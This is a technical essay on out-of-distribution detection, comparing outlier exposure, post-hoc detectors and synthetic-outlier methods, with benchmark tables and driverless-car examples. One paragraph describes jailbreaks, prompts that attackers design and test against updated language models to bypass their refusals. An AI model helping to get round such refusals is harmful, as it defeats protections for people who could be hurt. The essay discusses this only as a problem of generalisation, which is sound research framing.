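*The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) proves that, for detectors that use softmax confidence, reducing the outlier loss raises a lower bound on the classification loss under covariate shift. This does not prove that accuracy must fall, because the actual loss may be well above the bound, and classification loss also rises when a correct answer merely becomes less confident. But the experiments also suggest a conflict between detection and classification, since the methods with better detection all did significantly worse than the plain classifier on shifted images.

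Some covariate shifts make the task impossible, as *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) points out, and errors on those images do no harm if the detector flags them. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han account for this with a score that counts an image as correct if the system accepts it and gives the right class, or flags it when the classifier would have been wrong. Averaged over all thresholds, the score was 66.1% for a plain classifier and 62.3% for one trained with exposure to outliers, so better flagging did not make up for the loss of correct classifications.

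### Detectors that leave the classifier alone

The obvious way to avoid this loss of accuracy is to leave the classifier unchanged and build the detector from its existing outputs and features. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), several detectors of this kind kept average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C at the level of the unmodified network. They avoid the entire loss, but they also forgo any benefit of training on outliers.

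How well these detectors work also depends on how the classifier was trained. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 of them. Training recipes that blend pictures or paste parts of one into another raise accuracy but compress the features, so known and new classes overlap more. Some detectors, including ReAct and SCALE, got much worse as accuracy rose above the baseline, while others, such as GEN and GRAM, hardly changed.

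Training a second network on the same outliers, purely as a detector, would leave the original classifier unchanged. But Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a discriminator does worse when it doesn't share features with the classifier.

Engineers could instead model how common each input is among the ordinary data and flag the rarest. Li and colleagues object that rarity is not the same as the chance of having come from elsewhere. In their one-dimensional example, ordinary inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, outliers follow one centred on 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The ratio of the two densities is

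$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}=e^{2x-2}$$

At $x=2$, outliers are 7.4 times as dense as ordinary inputs, but at $x=-2$ they are only about 1/400 as dense. A perfect model of the ordinary data gives both points the same score because they are equally far from 0. Its AUROC is 85.5%, against 92.1% for a score that increases with $x$. A more accurate model of the ordinary data can't close this gap, which depends on where the outliers lie.

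Training can also keep outlier exposure but reduce the damage, for example by using fewer outliers. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026), a quarter of the artificial outliers gave most of the benefit without measurably hurting performance on ordinary objects.

Another approach is to include shifted pictures of known classes in training, so that the network learns to accept them. The SCONE method, from *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023), learns from an unlabeled mixture of ordinary, shifted and new-class pictures. In its main experiments, the shift was random noise added to CIFAR-10, and the training mixture contained pictures with the same noise, so the experiments can't show whether the benefit extends to fog. Shah could not try SCONE on the leaves because the training already used strong distortions, and anything stronger made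 the pictures unrecognisable.

### From ten classes to a thousand

Outlier exposure was the best training method that Wang, Vaze and Han tried on small benchmarks. Using 300,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers, they raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's average AUROC across six test datasets from 94.4% to 98.6%.

With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data, average AUROC barely changed, from 79.8% to 79.6%, because gains and losses cancelled out. AUROC rose from 85.2% to 94.3% on house numbers and from 79.3% to 88.4% on textures, but fell from 81.6% to 73.2% on one set of scenes.

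For larger tasks, they trained a ResNet-50 with outliers from either Places, a collection of scenes, or YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million photographs from Flickr. The table gives AUROC, using the largest logit as the score. The first two rows show results for detecting known classes under covariate shift, and the other four show results for detecting new classes, in the harder version of each test.

| Test | No exposure | Places | YFCC-15M |
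|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with distortions | 67.9% | 61.8% | 64.1% |
| Artistic renditions of ImageNet classes | 86.7% | 80.5% | 82.0% |
| New ImageNet classes | 75.1% | 75.6% | 72.6% |
| New bird species | 79.3% | 73.8% | 70.3% |
| New car models | 82.2% | 78.7% | 71.3% |
| New aircraft models | 82.6% | 79.2% | 66.6% |

The easier versions of the last four tests show much the same pattern. Across all ten tests, exposure to Places lowered AUROC on eight, and exposure to YFCC-15M lowered it on all ten. Lower figures in the first two rows might be acceptable, since a good classifier should still classify many of those pictures, but that reason doesn't apply to the new birds, cars and aircraft.

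Wang, Vaze and Han attribute the reversal to how close the training outliers are to the test outliers. They searched the ordinary data and training outliers together for the pictures with features most similar to those of test pictures. The nearest neighbours were training outliers in the CIFAR-10 tests, but often not in the large tests. Detection also got worse as the average distance from each test outlier to its nearest training outliers increased. A second, statistical measure of distance gave the same result.

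This is a correlation across a modest number of collections. A more direct test kept CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and replaced the Tiny Images outliers with a larger pool, YFCC-15M. On the original six collections, AUROC dropped only slightly, from 98.6% to 97.5%. On four harder tests with unseen classes, mostly from the same or a similar collection, it dropped from 93.6% to 88.6%, below the 90.3% of a classifier trained without outliers.

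If closeness between training and test outliers explains the early successes, benchmarks need to rule it out. The time-series benchmark in *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) takes its training outliers from the far group when the test outliers are near, and vice versa. However, the two training pools often differ in size, which makes the results harder to compare.

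Besides distance, mislabelled outliers probably contribute to the poor results with YFCC-15M. Its fifteen million Flickr photographs must include many birds, cars and aircraft, some of them belonging to the known classes. Training on these as outliers lowers the network's confidence on images it should recognise. They are also hard to remove from a collection large enough to cover many kinds of outlier.

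Choosing better outliers helped little. Training on Places images as outliers raised AUROC by 2.1 points on the easier new ImageNet classes and by 0.5 points on the harder ones. A picture of a beach does not teach a bird classifier which details separate one species from another, although blending outliers with ordinary pictures can make the outliers more similar to those pictures.

Pre-training didn't recover much either. Without exposure, a vision transformer pre-trained without labels beat the plain ResNet-50 by about one point on each of the same two tests. Wang, Vaze and Han also combined pre-training with exposure by fine-tuning CLIP, a model pre-trained on captioned pictures, on YFCC-15M outliers. They found no consistent relationship between performance and the distance to those outliers. They suspect exposure damaged the model, since CLIP had been trained on the same photographs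 it now had to treat as outliers.

### Learning the dataset instead of the content

Ordinary pictures and outliers usually come from different collections, which differ in sharpness, colour and framing as well as content. A network can reduce the outlier loss by recognising which collection a picture comes from. If all the road photographs come from one car's camera and all the outliers come from the web, the network may classify a deer in front of that camera as ordinary and a car in a web photograph as an outlier.

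*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a benchmark that penalises this shortcut. The benchmark divides test images by content, not by source dataset, so a dog from Tiny ImageNet counts as in-distribution for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Tiny ImageNet also serves as the training pool, and no labels show which of its images belong to known classes.

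A plain CIFAR-10 classifier had an AUROC of 92.9% and accepted 46.0% of outliers. Exposure to the whole pool made detection worse, with an AUROC of 88.9% and 50.5% of outliers accepted. Peng and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to superficial differences between the collections. The pool also contained examples of known classes, and the outlier loss trained the network to be less confident on them. The comparison doesn't separate this effect from overfitting.

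Their remedy is to sort the pool during training:

1. The network trains on the labeled pictures alone for 30 passes. The program then scores each of these pictures with a smoothed version of the largest logit, which is higher for more familiar pictures.
2. It scores every picture in the pool in the same way. Those above the 90th percentile of the labeled scores join the ordinary data, with the network's own answer as their label.
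3. For CIFAR-10, pictures below the 30th percentile become outliers, and the program leaves out everything in between. It repeats the sorting as training continues.
4. The network trains again on the final selection.

This raised AUROC to 97.5% and cut the share of accepted outliers to 13.1%, with slightly higher accuracy on known classes than the plain classifier. When the program had to assign every picture to one side or the other instead of leaving out the doubtful ones, the network accepted 20.5% of outliers. The gain was smaller with CIFAR-100, where AUROC was 84.5% with sorting, 78.5% with plain exposure, and 79.8% with the best method that used no outliers.

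Careful selection more than recovered the loss, but the conditions were favourable because Tiny ImageNet supplied both the training pool and some of the test pictures. The method is also sensitive to its thresholds. Changing them from the 90th and 30th percentiles to the 60th and 10th lowered AUROC to 74.6%, far below the plain classifier's.

A detector can also look better than it is if it recognises which collection an image came from. Shah's leaf classifier learned five classes (four diseases and healthy leaves) from 8,527 photographs. The training outliers were 1,600 varied pictures from ImageNet-O, and the test outliers were pictures of cars, textures and flowers from three other collections. The last three columns give AUROC.

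| Training | Accuracy on leaves | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 93.4% | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Outlier exposure | 93.6% | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Extra outlier class | 94.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

(Elsewhere in the paper, Shah gives 58% for plain softmax on flowers.)

These are large gains without any loss of accuracy, although Shah measured accuracy only on leaves from the same collection. The extra class's near-perfect scores seem to contradict the keyboard and porcupine experiment. Shah attributes these scores to having labeled outliers from the start and treats them as an upper bound.

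Another possible explanation is that the task was easy, because every ordinary picture shows an apple leaf in an orchard and no test outlier does. A network could score 100% by learning only what this one collection looks like. Such a network would be useful if a grower pointed the camera at the wrong thing, but none of the tests included a new disease on an apple leaf, which is probably the more important unknown for an orchard.

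Much of the gain from outlier exposure was also available without training on outliers. Shah replaced the softmax with five separate yes-or-no outputs, so the network could reject all five classes at once, and AUROC on flowers reached 79.4%. Another detector took features from the unchanged plain classifier and compared each picture's features with those of its nearest training leaves. It reached 81%. Outlier exposure was only slightly better, at 82.6%.

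## Why representative outliers are often unavailable

Shah's tests of the leaf classifier included no new disease of apple leaves, and nobody can photograph a new disease until a tree has caught it. Similarly, no collection of chest X-rays made before late 2019, however large, contained a case of COVID-19. Hendrycks and colleagues list unknown diseases among the things that outlier detection is supposed to find, so detecting them is a central use of the method, but the right training examples do not exist yet.

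Other outliers exist but are hard to record. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of detecting defects in industrial machines from their sounds. Engineers can collect plenty of recordings of machines in good order, but varied recordings of defective ones are much harder to collect because defects are infrequent. A factory could break machines on purpose, but that is expensive and would produce only the kinds of damage that someone thought of.

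Some events are too dangerous to stage. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a post about the company's driverless taxis, gives the example of a car suddenly cutting across three lanes of a freeway. Staging this realistically would put other drivers at risk, and Waymo calls such events really difficult to test in the real world.

Privacy and legal restrictions also limit access to representative outliers. A hospital may hold scans of a rare condition that would be ideal for training, but it generally can't pass them to an outside developer without the patients' consent or some other legal basis.

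An attacker can choose the outlier after training has finished. Developers train language models to refuse requests that could help with harmful acts such as cyberattacks, and attackers respond with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass those refusals. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, treats this as another form of distribution shift, because refusals protect people only if they generalize to such prompts. Developers can train on every jailbreak they know about, but attackers can test new ones on the updated model before using them.

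Even a good collection of outliers goes out of date. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure six days earlier, and that in a separate incident another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrections, but the department still found "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

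Road crews can close a different stretch every night, with the cones and signs in a different arrangement, and the corrections made after May evidently didn't cover the closures of November. Roadworks are hardly new to Waymo, though, and the training data may not be at fault. The construction-site incidents caused no injuries or collisions, and by Waymo's figures its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers.

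### The arithmetic of rare events

It is possible to calculate how much data a rare event requires. Suppose that an event has probability $p$ in each trial, where a trial might be a photograph, a taxi ride or a mile of driving, and that the trials are independent. The chance of missing the event in all of $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the number of trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once:

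$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

If an event has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each trial, it takes about 3 million trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A 95% chance of at least ten examples takes about 16 million trials, and collecting a thousand examples takes a billion on average.

Suppose instead that there are a thousand kinds of event, each with a probability of one in a million. Together they occur about once in every thousand trials, so the system will meet outliers regularly. After 3 million trials, each kind has a 5% chance of being absent from the collection, so about 50 kinds will be missing. About one in twenty later outliers will then be of an unrecorded kind. In practice some kinds are far rarer than others, and the rarest will be missing from any collection of realistic size.

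The assumption of independent trials is also optimistic. For example, a million street photographs taken in one summer contain no snow, even if snow is common in January.

Strictly speaking, a rare event from the ordinary source is in-distribution. Plaut makes a similar distinction, and doesn't count a failure as a generalisation failure if it already occurred in the training environment but too rarely for anyone to notice. The distinction makes little difference to a classifier whose training sample contains no example of the event.

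In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock used the same formula to calculate how far driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Cars with the human death rate would have to drive just as far to have a 95% chance of recording at least one fatal crash. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

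Fleets have since grown much larger. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock had thought impossible to cover before release. Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week. At that rate, an event that happens on one ride in a million has a 95% chance of occurring within six weeks, so finding events this rare is no longer much of an obstacle for Waymo.

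It is still an obstacle for rarer events and smaller operators. For an event that happens once in a billion rides, the same fleet would need about 115 years. The figure of 275 million miles also covers fatal crashes of all kinds. A kind that accounts for 1% of them would take 27.5 billion miles. Waymo's driverless miles also came after the decision to trust the cars on public roads, which is late for collecting training data. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles are constantly changing, so many of the older miles may come from a rather different system.

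### Outliers for tuning and testing

Engineers need separate outliers for training a detector, choosing settings such as the outlier weight $\lambda$, and measuring how well the finished detector works. If they use the same outliers for more than one of these purposes, the result will look better than it should.

Some early methods were tuned to the same sources of outliers used to test them. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* describes a detector that alters each image slightly to widen the gap in confidence between ordinary images and outliers. Its designers chose the settings separately for each source of test outliers. Another method, from 2018, trained a classifier together with a generator of artificial outliers, and its designers tuned both using samples from each test source. Hendrycks and colleagues object that nobody has such samples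 of real-world anomalies, and they do not consider their own results directly comparable with those of either method. They chose $\lambda$ early on, using a separate group of validation outliers.

This means collecting separate sets of outliers for training, tuning and testing, and the sets should contain different kinds of outliers as well as different examples. For example, engineers at a factory with recordings of five kinds of machine defect could train on two kinds, tune on one and test on the other two. Success on the two test kinds would be weak evidence about a sixth kind, and testing on more kinds would leave fewer for training.

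*Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses a benchmark that keeps training outliers separate from test outliers. It includes 158 datasets of signals such as heart recordings, body movements and sounds. Each dataset in turn supplies the ordinary data, and the rest supply the outliers. Outliers count as near if they are the same type of signal as the ordinary data, and far if they are not. One group is always used for training and the other for testing, so a network can't do well by memorising the quirks of a test dataset.

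Under this rule, training with outliers made only a small difference to the benchmark's own detector. On signals with several channels, the detector accepted 4.9% of near outliers, down from 6.1%, but 4.2% of far outliers, up from 3.3%. The increase is probably because the near group, which supplied the training outliers for the far test, is smaller and less varied. Blending those outliers with ordinary signals, which gets more variety out of a small set, reduced the share of far outliers accepted to 3.0%.

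Standard outlier exposure did far worse, accepting 76.1% of near outliers when softmax confidence was the score, compared with 62.5% for a plain classifier. The strict separation may not be the only reason, since many of the benchmark's collections have fewer than a hundred training examples and softmax confidence was already a poor score on these signals.

### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

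Engineers can also lose outliers they already have. For years, 80 Million Tiny Images was the usual source of outliers for tests on small images. It was convenient because its pictures were the same size as those in CIFAR-10, a relabeled subset of the collection.

Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and Bill Freeman created 80 Million Tiny Images in 2006. They copied more than 53,000 nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, and automatically downloaded the pictures that search engines returned for each, according to Silicon Republic's *80m images used to train AI pulled*. Nobody checked the results. In 2020, critics found nearly 2,000 images labeled with a racist slur, and VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* also mentions sexual photographs of women taken without their consent.

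The three creators apologised and took the dataset offline. In their statement, which The Next Web (2020) reprinted, they blamed the automated collection procedure and said the images were too numerous and, at 32 by 32 pixels, too small for people to check reliably by hand. Biometric Update's *MIT AI training dataset pulled down for racist, sexist, vulgar labels* quotes the rest of the statement, in which they withdrew the dataset permanently and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies.

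Despite the request, Wang, Vaze and Han used the dataset's images in work published in 2024. Researchers who respect the request can't repeat the 2018 CIFAR experiments with the original outliers. Wang, Vaze and Han also tried Flickr photographs, but these were a poor substitute on the harder tests.

The collection's size and variety made it useful but impossible to check. They also make it hard to remove known classes and test outliers.

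### Plaut's argument that shift is inevitable

Plaut, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that no amount of data collection will solve the problem in sufficiently general environments, because training cannot cover every situation that a system will meet. If it could, there would be no distribution shift. Plaut adds that the world keeps changing, so even data that covered everything possible on the day of training would miss situations that become possible later.

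Plaut accepts that a system can sometimes generalise correctly to situations it hasn't seen, but argues that this can't always happen, because the training data may not determine the right answer. Suppose a robot learned to make coffee on a worktop that held only mugs and ingredients. After deployment, there is a vase in the way. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the robot's training is consistent with all three. Its developers could add vases to the training data, but the same question would then arise for the next object they hadn't thought of.

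Plaut argues that constant supervision doesn't solve the problem either, because people are too slow and too few to check every action, and a second AI system supervising the first could make the same kind of mistake. Plaut therefore recommends training systems to recognise unfamiliar situations, ask for help and act cautiously until help arrives.

This argument is informal and depends heavily on what "general" means. A camera above a conveyor belt, in a closed room with fixed lighting, may run for years without recording anything its developers left out. The argument also doesn't establish how often shifts occur or how many are harmful. But the conclusion is hard to doubt for a car on public roads or an assistant that anyone can talk to.

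Asking for help, the recommended remedy, works only if the system notices that something is unfamiliar. Plaut describes experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The trained player collected it about 95% of the time. When the experimenters moved the coin elsewhere, the player ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. Using several established outlier detectors to decide when to ask for help worked no better than asking at random. Plaut suspects that moving one small coin is a subtler change than researchers usually design detectors to catch.

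### What large web collections leave out

For many purposes, examples of rare events are no longer hard to find, because the web pools the experience of so many people. Its collections now contain billions of pictures and pages. A road engineer doesn't need to wait for a deer to appear, because thousands of people have already photographed one, and the same is true of overturned lorries and flooded streets.

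The web contains only what somebody has recorded and made public. That excludes diseases and jailbreaks that have not yet appeared, and most hospital scans. It probably also excludes the sound of a cracked bearing in a particular model of pump. Hofmann and colleagues point out that even text can be scarce, for example when a system translates from a less widely spoken language.

Hofmann and colleagues designed their detector, AP-OOD, to work with however many training outliers are available, including none. Without outliers, its results varied by task. For a system that summarises news articles, AP-OOD accepted 4.7% of outliers, against 27.8% for the best earlier method in the comparison. For English-to-French translation, it accepted 70.4%, only slightly better than the earlier best of 77.1%.

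Developers can also create the missing examples. Waymo, which considers it "impossible to find every edge case on the road", uses simulated traffic to test some of the rarest events before its cars encounter them.

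## Making artificial outliers

Engineers who can't collect suitable outliers can make some. They start from the ordinary training data, or from a set of outliers they already have, and produce either complete images or points in the network's feature space. This saves the work of collecting and cleaning data. Engineers can also place the outliers where they think the classifier needs them, but real outliers may turn up somewhere else.

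### Noise and generated images

The simplest way to make an outlier is to add random noise to an ordinary photograph. When Hendrycks and colleagues tried this in 2018, the classifier quickly memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and detected new outliers no better than before. A network can reduce the outlier loss on noisy photographs of buses by detecting speckle, but this doesn't help it recognise a clean photograph of a deer as an outlier.

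More varied distortions work better. *Mixture Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Fine-Grained Settings* (Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2021) tested a method that distorts ordinary photographs in several ways and at several strengths. On four tasks, the method flagged between 5 and 24 percentage points more far outliers than the plain softmax score, but at most 3.4 points more near ones. This training is risky because it lowers the network's confidence on images such as a blurred photograph of a bus, which should still be classified as a bus. Accuracy on ordinary photographs rose by 0.8 points, but that doesn't show how well the classifier handles blurred ones.

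Another approach uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns random numbers into images and a discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. The two train against each other, which makes the images more realistic. Kimin Lee and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier alongside a GAN. The GAN produced images near the classifier's decision boundary, and the classifier learned to be unsure about them.

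Hendrycks and colleagues compared this method with training on real outliers, using the same network design throughout. FPR95 is again the share of ordinary images that the detector wrongly flags.

| Training | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 32.3% | 88.1% | 66.6% | 67.2% |
| GAN images | 37.3% | 89.6% | 66.2% | 69.3% |
| GAN images, then real outliers | 11.8% | 97.2% | 49.0% | 77.9% |

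On CIFAR-10, the GAN images improved AUROC but made FPR95 worse. This can happen because FPR95 depends heavily on the outliers that are hardest to detect. If enough of them have very low scores, the threshold has to drop to detect them, even when most outliers' scores have risen.

The comparison may understate what the GAN can do, because Hendrycks and colleagues used the default settings and a single network, whereas Lee and colleagues tuned separately for each kind of test outlier. GANs of this type couldn't reliably produce larger images or text, so Hendrycks and colleagues didn't try the method on those tasks.

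### Points sampled in feature space

A network's feature space has far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels, so it is easier to sample from. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, used this to make outliers without generating any images. VOS stands for virtual outlier synthesis. Each training step works as follows:

1. The network computes the features of a batch of ordinary examples, and the program adds them to a store of recent features for each class.
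2. The program calculates the mean of each class's features. It also calculates a single covariance matrix for all classes, which describes how features spread around their means. This treats each class as a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, cloud.
3. It draws random points from each cloud and keeps only those with a probability density below a small threshold, $\epsilon$. These are the virtual outliers.
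4. It passes the virtual outliers through the network's last layer, which gives logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$, and computes their *energy*:

$$E=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k}$$

5. It adds an extra term to the usual loss. This term trains a small additional network to separate ordinary examples from virtual outliers by their energy, and trains the classifier to make the two energies differ.

Energy is low when at least one logit is large, so it should be low for ordinary examples and high for outliers. After training, the additional network's output is the outlier score.

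Suppose that there are only two features, and that the features of cars are centred on (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. At distance $d$ from the centre, the density is

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-d^2/2}$$

The density is 0.159 at the centre and about 0.0018 at a distance of 3. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0018, the program keeps only points more than about 3 units from the centre. The chance that a random point lies that far out is $e^{-4.5}$, or 1.1%, so the program keeps about 111 points out of 10,000. Of these, 97% are less than 4 units from the centre, so the virtual outliers form a thin ring around the cars.

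The ring is even tighter in a realistic network with many features. With 1,000 independent features, a typical car is about 32 units from the centre, and only one random point in 10,000 is more than about 34 units away. If the Gaussian model is right, virtual outliers are only slightly farther from the centre than ordinary cars. If it is wrong, they may land among real cars or leave parts of the boundary uncovered.

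Another weakness of the rule in step 3 is that it checks a point's density only under the class that produced it. If lorries are centred on (4, 0), a virtual outlier from the car cloud could land at (3.5, 0), where lorries are common. This is less likely with many features, because a random step away from cars rarely leads towards lorries.

Du and colleagues tested VOS mainly on object detectors, which find and label each object in a picture. They trained one on driving scenes and tested it on objects from two other collections, after checking by hand that the pictures contained no known classes. With the energy score and no training outliers, the detector accepted 60.1% of the unknown objects from one collection and 55.0% from the other. Training with GAN images as outliers lowered these rates to 57.0% and 50.6%, and VOS lowered them to 44.3% and 35.5%. Performance on known objects hardly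 changed. The best earlier method in the comparison came close to VOS, with rates of 47.1% and 37.1%.

### Mixtures of ordinary images and outliers

In *fine-grained* classification tasks, the classes differ only in small details, as bird species do. Ordinary outlier exposure does little to help models detect near outliers on such tasks. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues plotted the features of known cars, unknown cars and training outliers. The training outliers covered only a small area, while the unknown cars were spread widely and often lay close to known ones.

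Their method, MixOE, fills some of the space in between by mixing an ordinary image $x_{\text{in}}$ with a collected outlier $x_{\text{out}}$. It chooses a random proportion $a$ between 0 and 1 and computes a new image and a new target:

$$\tilde{x}=a\,x_{\text{in}}+(1-a)\,x_{\text{out}},\qquad \tilde{y}=a\,y+(1-a)\,u$$

Here $y$ gives 100% to the correct class and $u$ gives every class the same probability. For a mixture of 70% bus and 30% deer, the road classifier's target is 76% for "bus" and 6% for each of the other four classes. The target confidence falls steadily as the share of deer grows. In a second version, the program pastes a rectangle from one image into the other instead of blending them.

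Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues tested both versions on aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds. Each task had 90 to 200 known classes. The near outliers were other classes from the same collection, and the far outliers came from the other three collections. The training outliers were web photographs, from which they had removed all pictures of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds. The table gives the share of outliers that the detector flagged while accepting 95% of ordinary images, averaged over three random choices of known classes. The MixOE figures are for the pasting version.

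| Task and test outliers | Plain softmax | Outlier exposure | MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, near | 21.4% | 20.1% | 29.5% |
| Cars, near | 56.1% | 52.5% | 68.9% |
| Butterflies, near | 32.8% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
| Birds, near | 22.4% | 21.4% | 26.7% |
| Aircraft, far | 71.2% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| Cars, far | 87.4% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Butterflies, far | 88.5% | 93.4% | 93.9% |
| Birds, far | 68.7% | 98.0% | 91.9% |

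MixOE was the only one of these methods to improve detection of near outliers, and it did so on all four tasks. It still missed almost three-quarters of the new bird species. Accuracy on known classes rose by 1.1 points on average. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that mixtures that are mostly a known bird act as extra training examples, which help when a class has only a few dozen photographs.

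The soft targets are important because combining ordinary outlier exposure with mixtures of known images gave similar inputs conflicting targets. Accuracy fell by up to 10%, and detection could be worse than with no outliers.

### Stretching a given set of outliers

Engineers can also alter collected outliers, rather than mix them with ordinary images, to cover a wider range of inputs. *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces DivOE, a method that does this during training. In each batch, DivOE changes the pixels of some outliers in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the outlier loss. This makes the network more confident in labelling a photograph of a deer as, say, a pedestrian. A fixed limit on the change to each pixel keeps the deer recognisable. The network then trains to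 be unsure about both the altered and the unaltered outliers.

Zhu and colleagues compared DivOE with several other methods on the same networks. The table shows the average share of test outliers that each detector accepted.

| Ordinary data | Energy score, no outliers | VOS | Outlier exposure | MixOE | DivOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32.8% | 34.3% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 11.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 70.9% | 27.7% | 35.3% | 24.8% |
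| ImageNet | 71.4% | 74.0% | 61.9% | 70.1% | 60.1% |

DivOE improves on outlier exposure consistently but only slightly. VOS, which needs no collected outliers, hardly differs here from the energy score alone. That may be partly because Zhu and colleagues briefly retrained classifiers that had already been trained, while Du and colleagues applied VOS from the start of training. MixOE does worse than ordinary outlier exposure on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so its success with birds and cars doesn't carry over to every task.

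Zhu and colleagues call their method extrapolation, but it extrapolates only in a limited sense. It finds variations of a deer that the network gets wrong, and doesn't turn the deer into another unknown object. With a large limit on pixel changes, performance fell back to about the level of ordinary outlier exposure, and altering every outlier in the batch could make performance worse.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, take a more theoretical approach to the same problem. They measure how far the real outliers are from the training outliers by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the examples in one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. Their method trains the network on the worst distribution of outliers within a chosen distance, $\rho$, of the training outliers.

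Under certain assumptions, they prove that the following holds with high probability:

$$R(\hat{w})\;\le\;\min_{w}R_\rho(w)\;+\;\lambda L\max\{W-\rho,\,0\}\;+\;\text{sampling error}$$

$R(\hat{w})$ is the trained network's expected loss on ordinary inputs and real outliers combined. $R_\rho(w)$ is the same loss for a network with parameters $w$, with the real outliers replaced by the worst outliers within distance $\rho$. $W$ is the distance between the real and training outliers, $L$ limits how quickly the outlier loss can change as an input moves, and $\lambda$ is the outlier weight.

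If the real outliers are 12 units away and $\rho$ is 10, the middle term is only $2\lambda L$. If they are 50 units away, it is $40\lambda L$, and the guarantee may be too weak to be useful. Increasing $\rho$ reduces this term but increases the first, because the network has to handle harder outliers. Nobody can calculate the best $\rho$ in advance, since $W$ depends on outliers that have not yet appeared.

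In practice, the program searches for the worst change to each outlier's features, with a penalty that keeps the average change near $\rho$. Compared with ordinary outlier exposure, training this way on outliers from the since-withdrawn 80 Million Tiny Images reduced the share of test outliers accepted from 4.7% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 43.1% to 29.7% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, the share fell from 46.7% to 19.4% for house numbers but only from 54.3% to 49.4% for one collection of scenes. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and CIFAR-100 as the near outliers, the share fell from 29.4% to 25.5%. When both $\rho$ and the search steps were very large, training could fail altogether.

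### Altered GAN images and mixed features

Two more recent methods return to using only ordinary data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier fed a GAN trained only on ordinary images random numbers with twice the usual variance. It produced about 10,000 distorted images that didn't look like any known class. During training, they changed every pixel of each image by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the image's energy, so that the network would score it as more ordinary, though it wouldn't look more ordinary to a person. They then trained the network to make uncertain predictions on these images.

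The table shows the average AUROC over eight test collections, using the energy score.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 86.9% | 81.8% |
| GAN images | 93.8% | 84.4% |
| GAN images with random noise | 96.6% | 91.1% |
| GAN images changed to lower their energy | 96.8% | 93.7% |

Unlike in the 2018 results, GAN images helped here even without alteration. The GAN was more advanced, and Botschen and colleagues deliberately sampled unusual images from it. On CIFAR-10, however, random noise gave almost all of the further improvement. Two of the eight test collections were pure noise, which probably favoured both kinds of alteration. ViM, a detector that uses no training outliers, did better than the unaltered GAN images, reaching 95.1% on CIFAR-10 and 90.1% on CIFAR-100.

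On CIFAR-100, all versions did worse on test images closer to the known classes, but the energy-lowering version held up best. Accuracy on known classes dropped slightly, from 75.5% to 74.8%. A stronger, multi-step search for low-energy images did worse than the single step.

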